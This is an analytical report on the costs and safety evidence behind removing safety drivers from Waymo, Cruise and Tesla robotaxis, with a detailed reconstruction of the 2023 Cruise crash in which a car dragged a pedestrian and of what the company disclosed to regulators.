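Disengagement counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. Waymo's paper includes every exit from automated driving, while California's rules cover only certain safety-related ones. Companies also test on different roads. Even with the same software, a nervous driver will record more disengagements than an inattentive one. In Tempe, the operator disengaged the system by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the fatal impact, which a bare count would treat the same as a routine takeover.

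A takeover can also cause harm. The NTSB records an earlier case in which an Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

Disengagement counts are more useful within one company. If the routes, rules and drivers stay the same, a falling rate of safety-related disengagements suggests that the software is improving. The individual cases are even more useful because engineers can test later software against them, as Waymo does. A company loses this source of information when it removes the driver.

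### The cost of each life saved

The value of a safety driver depends on the death rate without one:

Cost per life saved = driver's cost per mile ÷ (deaths per mile without the driver × share of those deaths the driver prevents)

At $30 an hour and 15 mph, the driver costs $2 a mile. The earlier labour formula gave $3.33 because it counted only paid miles, but this figure covers every mile because an empty car can also kill someone. If the car without a driver would kill people at NHTSA's estimated 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, and the driver would prevent every death, the wages over that distance would be $200 million, or about $182 million per life saved. At the older rate of 1.2, each life saved would cost $167 million.

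Governments compare such costs with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million, for a base year of 2025. This is the total that 100,000 people would pay to prevent one expected death if each paid $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. On these assumptions, a safety driver in a car as safe as the average human-driven one costs almost 13 times the value the department places on the same benefit.

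Dividing $2 by $14.2 million gives a break-even point of 14.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this figure.

| Assumption | Break-even deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driver prevents every death, $30 an hour, 15 mph | 14.1 | 13 |
| Driver costs $35 an hour | 16.4 | 15 |
| Driver prevents three-quarters of deaths | 18.8 | 17 |
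| Driver prevents half of deaths | 28.2 | 26 |
| Car averages 30 mph | 7.0 | 6 |
| Prevented injuries are worth as much as prevented deaths | 7.0 | 6 |

Some test cars may well have been that dangerous. Uber's 50,000 trips around its 11.2-mile Tempe loop come to about 560,000 miles. If its whole fleet drove ten times that far, which is a guess, Herzberg's death would imply a rate of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, even with safety drivers aboard. One death is weak evidence, and choosing a fleet because it had a death exaggerates the rate. But a rate above the break-even point is plausible for software that could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

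### Injuries, consent and uncertainty

The last row of the table is only an illustration, but injuries belong in the calculation. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives a way to value them on a basis comparable to deaths. Waymo's Phoenix results suggest that minor injuries alone would not justify the driver. At $2 a mile, 6.1 million miles of supervision cost $12.2 million, or about $940,000 for each of the 13 riskier collisions that operators avoided or made less severe. That is a lot to pay to prevent crashes that were unlikely to injure anyone severely. The case for keeping the driver rests mainly on crashes too rare to appear in 6.1 million miles.

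Pedestrians' lack of consent is a harder problem. A passenger can refuse to ride in a robotaxi, but Herzberg had no say in Uber's test and would have gained nothing from its lower costs. Ordinary drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, so the objection is strongest when robotaxis are more dangerous than the traffic they replace. At 13 times the human death rate, removing the driver would leave pedestrians much worse off even if the overall benefits just equalled the costs.

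A company's break-even point may also differ from society's. The company pays all of the driver's wages, while the victim and their family bear most of the loss from a death. If each death cost the company $5 million, removing the driver would save it money as long as its cars killed fewer than 40 people per 100 million miles. But a death can cost a company far more than compensation. After the Tempe crash, Uber closed its operation there and stopped testing on all public roads for nine months.

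The car's true death rate without a driver is the hardest number to find. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about three divided by the number of miles driven without a death. For 6.1 million miles, that upper limit is 49 deaths per 100 million miles, or 45 times the human rate.

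This uncertainty favours keeping the driver for longer. Suppose a company is 90% sure its car matches the human death rate but sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 150 deaths per 100 million miles. The expected rate is then 16, which is above the break-even point of 14.1, even though the car probably matches the human rate.

By the same rule of thumb, a company would need about 21 million miles without a real or simulated death to rule out a rate above the break-even point. At $2 a mile, the drivers for those miles would cost $43 million. Showing that the car is at least as safe as the average human driver would take about 270 million miles and $545 million. By 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, but its vehicles and software had changed since it began in 2009. Each major change makes the older miles weaker evidence of how safe the current car would be without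 a safety driver.

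## When and on what grounds did Waymo, Cruise and Tesla remove the driver?

Waymo, Cruise and Tesla all removed the safety driver long before their cars had covered the 270 million miles needed to show they were at least as safe as the average human driver. They relied instead on grounds such as simulations, permits and supervised miles.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road testing with a person at the wheel begins | 2009 | 2015 | 2024, for ride-hailing |
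| Driver's seat empty on public roads | 2017 | December 2020 | June 2025 |
| Driverless rides open to the public | October 2020 | February 2022 | January 2026 |
| Time between the last two steps | About 3 years | 14 months | 7 months |

Tesla's robotaxis had nobody in the driver's seat in June 2025, but safety monitors still sat elsewhere in the cars. It was reasonable for the last interval to be somewhat shorter, because later companies could copy methods that Waymo had to invent, and sensors and computers had improved. But Tesla had much less time to learn how its cars behaved with nobody at the wheel.

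### Waymo's slow start in Arizona

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its early tests relied on a person to step in when the software failed. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo staff, the company decided because of those tests to build a car that never needs a human driver. Waymo therefore planned to remove the driver well before it had a taxi service, citing safety.

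Waymo still makes this argument. In August 2026 it called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a fully self-driving one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took this as a criticism of Tesla. The argument suits Waymo, which chose a different approach, but the Tempe crash is good evidence that people supervise nearly reliable software badly.

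In 2017 Waymo started carrying passengers around Phoenix and ran its first cars there with an empty driver's seat. Arizona had no equivalent of California's series of permits, so the timing was largely Waymo's decision. It then moved slowly, and in early 2020 only 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in Arizona, or 50 to 200 rides, were driverless. By the end of September 2020 its cars had driven over 20 million miles in automated mode, of which 74,000, or 0.4%, were driverless. Waymo opened driverless rides to the Phoenix public that October.

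Money may have played some part in Waymo's decision to remove the driver. In March 2020, seven months before the public launch, it raised $2.25 billion in its first funding round with outside investors. But its parent was one of the world's richest companies, so Waymo could afford to pay drivers for longer than most start-ups.

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026), and in October the company said it was completing over 500,000 paid rides a week.

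Waymo still uses some safety drivers. According to Webb and colleagues, when Waymo moves into new places or conditions, employees first drive the cars manually, then supervise the software from the driver's seat, and leave the car only after a separate decision that it is ready. Transdev was still recruiting operators for Waymo's cars in 2025.

### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Each decision covers one vehicle model, one configuration of the driving system, one operating domain and one use, such as carrying passengers around a Phoenix suburb with nobody at the wheel. Approval for that suburb says nothing about downtown San Francisco. Webb and colleagues group the evidence under three headings:

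- For the hardware, Waymo fits backup brakes and steering, which it considers necessary in a driverless car, and tests how the car responds when parts fail.
- For the driving, engineers list hazards, test the software in chosen scenarios and run it through simulated deployments. These include replays of recorded drives and the takeover simulations behind the Phoenix results. The engineers measure whether the car avoids crashes, completes trips without a driver and obeys traffic rules.
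- For operations, Waymo prepares its remote assistants, plans its response to incidents and agrees procedures with police and fire services.

*Collision Avoidance Testing* is one of the scenario programmes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) sets out how it works:

1. Waymo assembles a set of specific scenarios for the operating domain.
2. It runs the software version that it wants to release through each scenario in simulation.
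3. It scores every run for collisions and serious injuries.
4. It combines the scores and compares them with acceptance criteria from the test's stated objectives.
5. It checks the result against its other readiness methods, and may change the scope or scale of the driverless service if they point to a problem.

If the software did poorly with cyclists at night, for example, Waymo could launch in daylight only, or keep drivers in the cars after dark.

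A safety case combines such results into a single argument. Webb and colleagues discuss UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that Underwriters Laboratories wrote with Edge Case Research, Mike Wagner's consultancy. The claim that a car is acceptably safe without a driver in Phoenix might rest on narrower claims, such as that it brakes for people who cross away from a crosswalk and that it can still stop if its main computer fails. Uber could not have supported the claim about pedestrians in 2018, and writing it down might have revealed this before Herzberg's death.

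Waymo said in 2020 that no single published approach, including UL 4600, was fully sufficient. An outside review, *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), nonetheless describes Waymo's method in terms similar to UL 4600's, as a collection of arguments and acceptance criteria that the company keeps evaluating and refining.

According to the same review, Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until it deploys the cars. This is realistic, since simulation alone cannot confirm that a simulation is accurate. It also means that driverless service is the final test of those predictions, and that pedestrians and other drivers are part of the test. The test was small because Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in about three years.

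Waymo's final decision rests on judgement. The Waymo Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, resolves safety questions about coming deployments. Waymo approves a deployment when it concludes that the system is ready and creates no "unreasonable risks to safety". Webb and colleagues write that the company examines a deployment most closely when it removes the operator, because nobody aboard can then limit the consequences of an error. They do not quantify unreasonable risk, and product executives have an interest in launching.

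Waymo released the paper in October 2020, together with the Phoenix crash data that Schwall and colleagues analysed. Public driverless rides began that same month, and Waymo had first tested cars with an empty driver's seat about three years earlier, so outsiders had no real chance to challenge the evidence beforehand. They could at least see what kind of evidence Waymo had used.

### Cruise and the plan for 5,000 cars

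Cruise received a California testing permit in June 2015, and General Motors bought the company the following March. The state made it apply separately for each step towards a driverless taxi business:

- In October 2020 the DMV allowed Cruise to test without a safety driver, which it began doing in San Francisco that December.
- In September 2021 the DMV allowed it to give driverless rides to the public. Co-founder Kyle Vogt took the company's first driverless ride in November, and Cruise opened the service to the public in February 2022.
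- In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge fares, during limited hours and in certain areas of San Francisco.

Cruise was therefore selling driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo was, although Waymo had emptied its first driver's seats three years earlier.

The permits are evidence that Cruise satisfied its regulators at each step, but they show little about what its managers knew or how they weighed it. SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, but under the terms GM announced, it would pay $1.35 billion of that only once the cars were ready for commercial deployment. By January 2021, investors valued Cruise at $30 billion. In March 2022, a month after the service opened to the public, GM bought SoftBank's stake and invested a further $1.35 billion.

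The SoftBank deal came close to paying Cruise to remove the driver, because the company stood to gain $1.35 billion if its cars were judged ready. Investors often make payments conditional on milestones, and a company can reach a milestone honestly. But the people who decided whether the cars were ready worked for the company that would receive the money.

In September 2022 Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco. It planned to increase the fleet to 5,000, and aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030. Sacra's estimate of Waymo's revenue in early 2026 works out at about $118,000 a year per car. At that rate, Cruise would have needed around 8,500 cars to reach its 2025 target. Safety drivers for that many cars, at $140,000 per car, would have cost about $1.2 billion a year, so the target made sense only without them. Cruise lost $561 million in the first quarter of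 2023.

In January 2023, San Francisco's city government asked the utilities commission to reject applications from Cruise and Waymo for longer commercial hours. It complained that Cruise's cars had stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes, blocked buses and other transit, and entered emergency scenes where firefighters were working. Removing the driver contributed to these problems, since a driver could have moved a stalled car in seconds.

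The commission postponed its hearing twice, then approved the applications by three votes to one on 10 August 2023. Both companies could now charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout the city. By October Cruise was also operating in Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, which suggests its fleet had grown about ninefold in 14 months, though the recall may have included cars not in daily service. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

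The expansion is harder to defend than the original removal. If each car stalls as often as before, a fleet nine times larger blocks streets nine times as often. Cruise may have had good evidence that its cars braked well for pedestrians, but that would not have addressed the city's complaint.

### Tesla's monitors and chase cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in April 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road by 2020 and that its cars would need no driver oversight by the second quarter of that year. Tesla missed its target for ending driver oversight by more than five years.

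Tesla tested ride-hailing with its own employees in California from early 2024, with drivers supervising the cars. It opened a public service in Austin on 22 June 2025, using modified Model Ys with safety monitors aboard. Some early riders posted videos of cars entering the wrong lane, braking suddenly and dropping people off in intersections. NHTSA contacted the company the day after the launch.

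Texas had no equivalent of the permits that Cruise had needed, so Tesla could largely choose its own date. It took the monitors out of a few Austin cars in January 2026. Tesla had fallen far short of its 2025 expansion goals, and Deutsche Bank analysts said that January that the rollout was "clearly tracking behind schedule".

The public crash record gave Tesla little reason to remove the monitors when it did. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. Electrek, in making a similar estimate, had pointed out that every car in the reported mileage carried a monitor whose job was to prevent crashes. Some of the crashes were trivial, including one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph (Fortune, 2026), so the count doesn't show that the cars were likely to kill anyone.

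Tesla seems to have replaced some of the monitors with chase cars at first. This cannot have saved money, because a chase car needs its own driver and is a second vehicle to buy and charge. It might have been a sensible intermediate step that let Tesla observe how the cars drove without a monitor while keeping somebody nearby. It would also have let the company announce driverless rides before it was ready to run the cars unaccompanied, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

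Tesla's driverless miles grew slowly until the summer. The company reported 380,000 in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) gives a later total, as does Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), which puts it at 3.1 million.

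| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles so far | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 0 | – |
| 22 July | 380,000 | 2,100 |
| 3 September | 1 million | 14,400 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 47,000 |

At 60,000 miles a year per car, about 13 cars in full-time use could have driven all the miles recorded in the first six months. Tesla said in January that it planned to enter seven more cities by the end of June, but it had added only Dallas and Houston by then. It added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July.

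Tesla's turning point came in August. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported signs on 20 August that the whole Austin service had gone driverless, citing 170 rides in 54 cars. A week earlier, the driverless fleet had 28 cars. Teslarati links a jump in mileage to Tesla's decision to remove monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. By October, Tesla's cars were covering more driverless miles every two days than Waymo's had covered between 2017 and September 2020.

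Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November, bringing the total to eight markets in Texas and Florida, and extended the service to 24 hours a day in all of them. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October and that Musk called it no contest. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

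In the Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car, because California's permit rules require one. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares the 13 million test miles that Waymo documented in the state before its commercial driverless permit with the 562 that Tesla has documented since 2016. The comparison suggests that Tesla removed safety drivers first in places where it did not need a formal testing record. It understates Tesla's experience, however, because customers have driven enormous distances with the company's supervised software.

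### Why the Cybercab cannot take its driver back

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began giving rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee sitting in a production model could not steer it. The three companies' earlier removals of the driver were all reversible. If a software update went wrong or a regulator lost confidence, the company could put employees back in the driver's seat the next day, as long as it could find and pay them.

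Tesla can still put a monitor aboard. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes a crash in August in which a Cybercab with a monitor inside drove into a large pothole in a car park. But the monitor takes one of the two seats, leaving room for only one passenger, and brings back the labour cost that the car was designed to avoid. Tesla uses Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels and human drivers for road tests in states where it has no driverless permit. To put safety drivers in the production fleet, it would have to rebuild those cars with steering wheels too.

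By 21 October, Texas had authorised 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys for driverless operation, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). The Cybercabs, which have no place for a driver, made up more than half of Tesla's authorised fleet in the state. On the weekend of the Formula 1 race later that month, Tesla had just over 50 Cybercabs in service in Austin, out of 463 on the state's register.

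Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026) quotes Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, as saying that the Cybercab production line was "currently outpacing our deployments". The line can build more than 125,000 cars a year. This creates a new kind of financial pressure, because a Cybercab that isn't ready for driverless service sits in a car park, whereas a Model Y in the same position can carry passengers with a driver or be sold to an ordinary customer.

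### What Tesla has published

Two months before the first monitors left, Tesla released its most detailed safety figures so far, after Waymo's Mawakana publicly called for companies to share more data. The figures covered Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software Tesla sells to car owners. Tesla's main claim was that owners in North America drive about 5 million miles with the software between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*).

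Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that differences in crash reporting could push the national average it uses for comparison up or down. The bigger difficulty is that those owners are still driving, so their record measures the person and the software together. A good result could come from excellent software or from attentive people correcting mediocre software. Miles between crashes cannot separate the two, whereas Waymo's takeover simulations were an attempt to do so.

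Tesla gave figures for driverless cars only after it had removed the monitors. On the July earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said that the cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Live in the Future (2026), a small website, calculated that human drivers would have had a 34.8% chance of the same result. This implies that they would average about 1.06 notable crashes over that distance (the chance of none is e^−λ for an average of λ), or one per 360,000 miles. Tesla would have needed nearly 1.1 million miles without a notable incident to reduce the chance to 5%. It passed one million miles only in early September, about two weeks after its Austin service had apparently gone fully driverless.

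By October Tesla had more impressive figures. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla's Robotaxi Safety Report covers 3.1 million driverless miles and lists no injuries caused by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. If that is a fair benchmark, human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of covering that distance without causing an injury collision.

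The absence of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker evidence. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 0.52 such collisions, which implies a 59% chance of having none. 3.1 million miles can only rule out death rates above roughly 97 per 100 million miles, or 88 times the human rate.

The report counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, and AutoGuide notes that it leaves out miles driven with monitors aboard. Leaving out those miles is reasonable in a report on driverless operation, but it also excludes crashes from the months before removal, which are the evidence most relevant to the decision. Outsiders can't easily get this evidence elsewhere, because Tesla withholds the descriptions of its crashes from NHTSA's public database as confidential business information. EVXL notes that Waymo and Zoox publish theirs.

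### Did money or evidence set the timing?

If cost decided the timing, a company would remove its drivers when it had less money or its investors grew more impatient, whereas a company waiting for the software to be ready would do so after new evidence that it can operate without a safety driver.

Drivers' wages do not explain why a company removes its drivers in one month rather than another, since it could have saved those wages from the first day of testing. The total was also small while the fleets were small. One driver for each of Cruise's 100 cars in 2022 would have cost about $14 million a year, and the company soon lost 40 times as much in a single quarter. One for each of the 200 or so driverless cars that Tesla was running in early September 2026 would cost $28 million a year, compared with a profit of $787 million in the third quarter alone.

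Removing the driver could also strengthen investors' belief in a future driverless fleet of thousands or millions of cars. Tesla's shares rose by more than 5% on the day of the Cybercab launch. Live in the Future had put the company's value in July at $3 million per driverless mile, or about $1.1 trillion, and 5% of that is over $50 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but on these figures a convincing demonstration was worth far more to Tesla than the monitors' pay. A demonstration needs only a few cars, but a cautious company would also start with a few, so the early stages are hard to interpret.

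**Waymo** fits the readiness explanation best. It tested with drivers for eight years before its first tests without them, and for over two years after those tests it kept drivers on more than 90% of its Phoenix rides. The March 2020 funding round is a possible counterexample, but Waymo was already giving driverless rides by then and expanded only gradually afterwards. Its Phoenix data covered too few miles to show much about the risk of deaths, so Waymo's executives were relying on simulations to judge that risk. There is too little public evidence to say whether they were right to rely on them for the 2017 decision.

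It is unclear from the record why **Cruise** first removed its drivers. It had the permits it needed, but it also expected the SoftBank money. Its later expansion looks much more like a response to financial pressure. Between September 2022 and October 2023, the city's complaints grew and Cruise made huge losses, yet it kept expanding its fleet towards a revenue target that it could not meet with drivers aboard. Managers who saw stalled cars as a nuisance rather than a danger might have made the same choices in good faith, but they would still have been expanding despite the city's evidence against it.

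Pressure on the company explains Tesla's first removal of drivers, in January 2026, better than the published evidence does. Tesla was behind schedule, its monitored cars had a poor crash record, and its favourable statistics came from cars with drivers. The slow growth that followed is evidence against this explanation, because a company that cared only about appearances could have removed the drivers from many more cars in the spring. Elluswamy said in October that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Quarterly profit had fallen by 29% in a year, so Tesla had a strong financial reason to expand faster if it thought it could.

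Tesla removed the driver more widely in August, after 380,000 driverless miles without a notable incident. That record is consistent with Tesla acting because the cars were ready, but it covers too few miles to prove much. The removal also came four months after Tesla started volume production of a car that cannot use a driver, and two weeks before that car's public launch. Tesla may have internal simulations that would justify both dates. Unless it publishes them, the production schedule explains the August timing at least as well as the safety record does.

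## What happened when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023?

Less than two months after Cruise won permission to sell driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco, one of its cars ran over a woman and drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The car had no passengers or employees aboard.

Two investigations examined the crash and what followed. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, examined what Cruise told the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their evidence into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, because the company was trying to regain its regulators' trust.

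### Fifth and Market, 9:29 p.m.

On 2 October 2023 the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the kerb lane. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table count from when the Cruise car hit her.

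| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
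| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Moving | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled, and the police judged that driver most at fault. Quinn Emanuel's report stresses that the Cruise car would not have hit the woman without the first collision. Koopman accepts this but considers it an incomplete explanation, because a robotaxi has to cope with other people's crashes as well as its own mistakes.

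### Why the car hit her

The Cruise car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the car may also have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down or take other care around a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

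Nearly two seconds before the Nissan struck the woman, the paths that Cruise's software predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software did not check whether the two might collide, so it could not slow the robotaxi in anticipation of a crash in the next lane.

After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The car began braking just over half a second after she landed in its lane, in response to an unidentified object in the road. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she landed.

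Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. That makes the crash more worrying than a breakdown, because other Cruise cars with the same software would probably have done the same. According to Koopman, some Cruise staff defended the design by calling the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the scenario was unusual, a person in the road beside a moving car is a common hazard, and the car can slow down without predicting where she will land.

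### How a safety manoeuvre dragged her

Cruise's software chose its response to a crash according to where the impact seemed to be. Exponent's account of the next two seconds runs as follows:

1. The woman was so low and close to the bumper that the car's lidar, its laser sensors, could see only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
2. The collision software looked up the latest tracking data to find the point of impact. The data did not match her real position, so the software recorded a hit on the side of the car.
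3. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact called for a milder response, which was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

A third error involved the car's own position, Carrier Management reported. Koopman describes it as a mapping error that contributed to the decision to move. The car was already in the kerb lane, so with a correct map it might have stayed where it was.

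A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified them as part of a person. At 3.8 seconds a front wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement, and the software treated this as a loss of traction. The resulting mismatch in wheel speeds eventually stopped the car. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

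The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Stopping Fails* that this approach assumes a car is less dangerous when it moves less. Pulling over fits that assumption poorly because the car has to move more before it can stop. The extra movement may be sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, when staying in the lane could cause a second crash. When a person is under the car, any movement is worse than blocking traffic. The software could choose correctly only if it had everyone's location, and it had lost track of the pedestrian it had just hit.

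Tandon and colleagues list the crash among cases in which robotaxis caused trouble by stopping. In most of those cases the car blocked the road, but this woman would have been better off if the car had stayed where it stopped. The two problems may be linked, because Koopman suspects that public anger about stalled robotaxis led Cruise to design its cars to clear the road so readily. If he is right, removing the driver contributed to the injury in two ways. With nobody in the car to move it when it stalled, Cruise had more reason to make the software move it automatically. There was also no driver to stop the car when the software moved it at the wrong moment.

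### Would a driver have prevented either injury?

A safety driver who reacted only when the woman landed in the lane could not have prevented the robotaxi's first impact with her. She was 21.5 feet away, and at 18.4 mph the car covers 27 feet in a second. A driver who reacted when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to start braking. With the one-second reaction time and hard braking assumed earlier, the car would have stopped roughly 35 feet short of where it hit her.

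According to Koopman, Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. He thinks a safety driver might have begun slowing earlier, when the woman became stuck in the road. An alert driver would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly. But safety drivers often wait to see whether the software will respond, and a complacent one could easily have spent those two seconds waiting.

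It is much clearer that a safety driver could have stopped the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. A safety driver would also have had 1.8 seconds between the impact and the start of the pullover, enough time to press the brake and hold it. Even someone as distracted as the operator in Tempe would probably have felt the wheel go over something and stopped the car within a few feet.

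It is harder to say how much injury this would have prevented. The woman had already been hit twice and gone under a wheel before the dragging began. The DMV said the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some, while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that a safety driver was not the only way to avoid the dragging. Cruise could also have made its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The rule would have had to cover every collision, because this car's software didn't register that it had hit a pedestrian. Cars would have blocked a lane for a little longer after minor bumps, which is a small drawback compared with this injury or a driver's wages.

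### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, had a video and audio connection to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. One later described seeing her on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and the other recalled seeing the car already pulling over. These accounts come from a Cruise employee's interview notes. Quinn Emanuel could not check them, because one contractor declined an interview and the other did not reply.

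The assistants could not have prevented the dragging, which began 1.83 seconds after the impact. If one of them had connected at five seconds and had a stop command available, the command would have reached the car at 6.3 seconds, using the 1.3 seconds allowed earlier for a remote driver's reaction and signal delay. The car had started stopping by itself half a second before that. A faster connection might have shortened the dragging slightly. Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved on its own and that the remote staff gave no input until it had finally stopped.

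The remote staff could have helped more after the crash. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after it happened, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called. Firefighters and police, who arrived about six minutes later, had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. The remote centre classed the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise did not raise it to the most serious category for two hours.

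The remote assistants had apparently seen a pedestrian on the bonnet, so they would probably have told the car to stay put if a rule had required their approval. But the same people, or colleagues working from their information, then described the crash as minor, which raises some doubt about whether such a rule would have worked.

What they knew also took hours to reach Cruise's managers. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photographs and videos. But the wider company did not get a clear message until 3:45 a.m., when Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

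### What Cruise told regulators on 3 October

Overnight, Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. Their complaint was fair, but it shaped what they said later. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people. Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Well into the afternoon, its press team was still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

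Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. Its staff did not plan to mention the dragging unless asked.

| Official body | What it saw on 3 October | Did Cruise discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, and that Wood once paused at the impact and never restarted | No, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
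| DMV | The full video according to most of Cruise's attendees, or a version ending at the first stop according to the DMV | No, and Cruise did not upload the full video until 13 October |
| Utilities commission | Nothing. Cruise's employee said he offered the video by phone, and the commission's analyst said he did not | No, and Cruise did not send the video until 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, as many as six times | Yes, after an official asked about the movement |

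Notes from Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a senior lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue". During the meeting, people from both Cruise and NHTSA agreed that the last thing anyone would want was to move a car with a pedestrian underneath. They were probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

NHTSA also requires written reports covering the events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports. A paralegal prepared both, and the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the one-day report. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report in November, after General Motors pressed for fuller disclosure.

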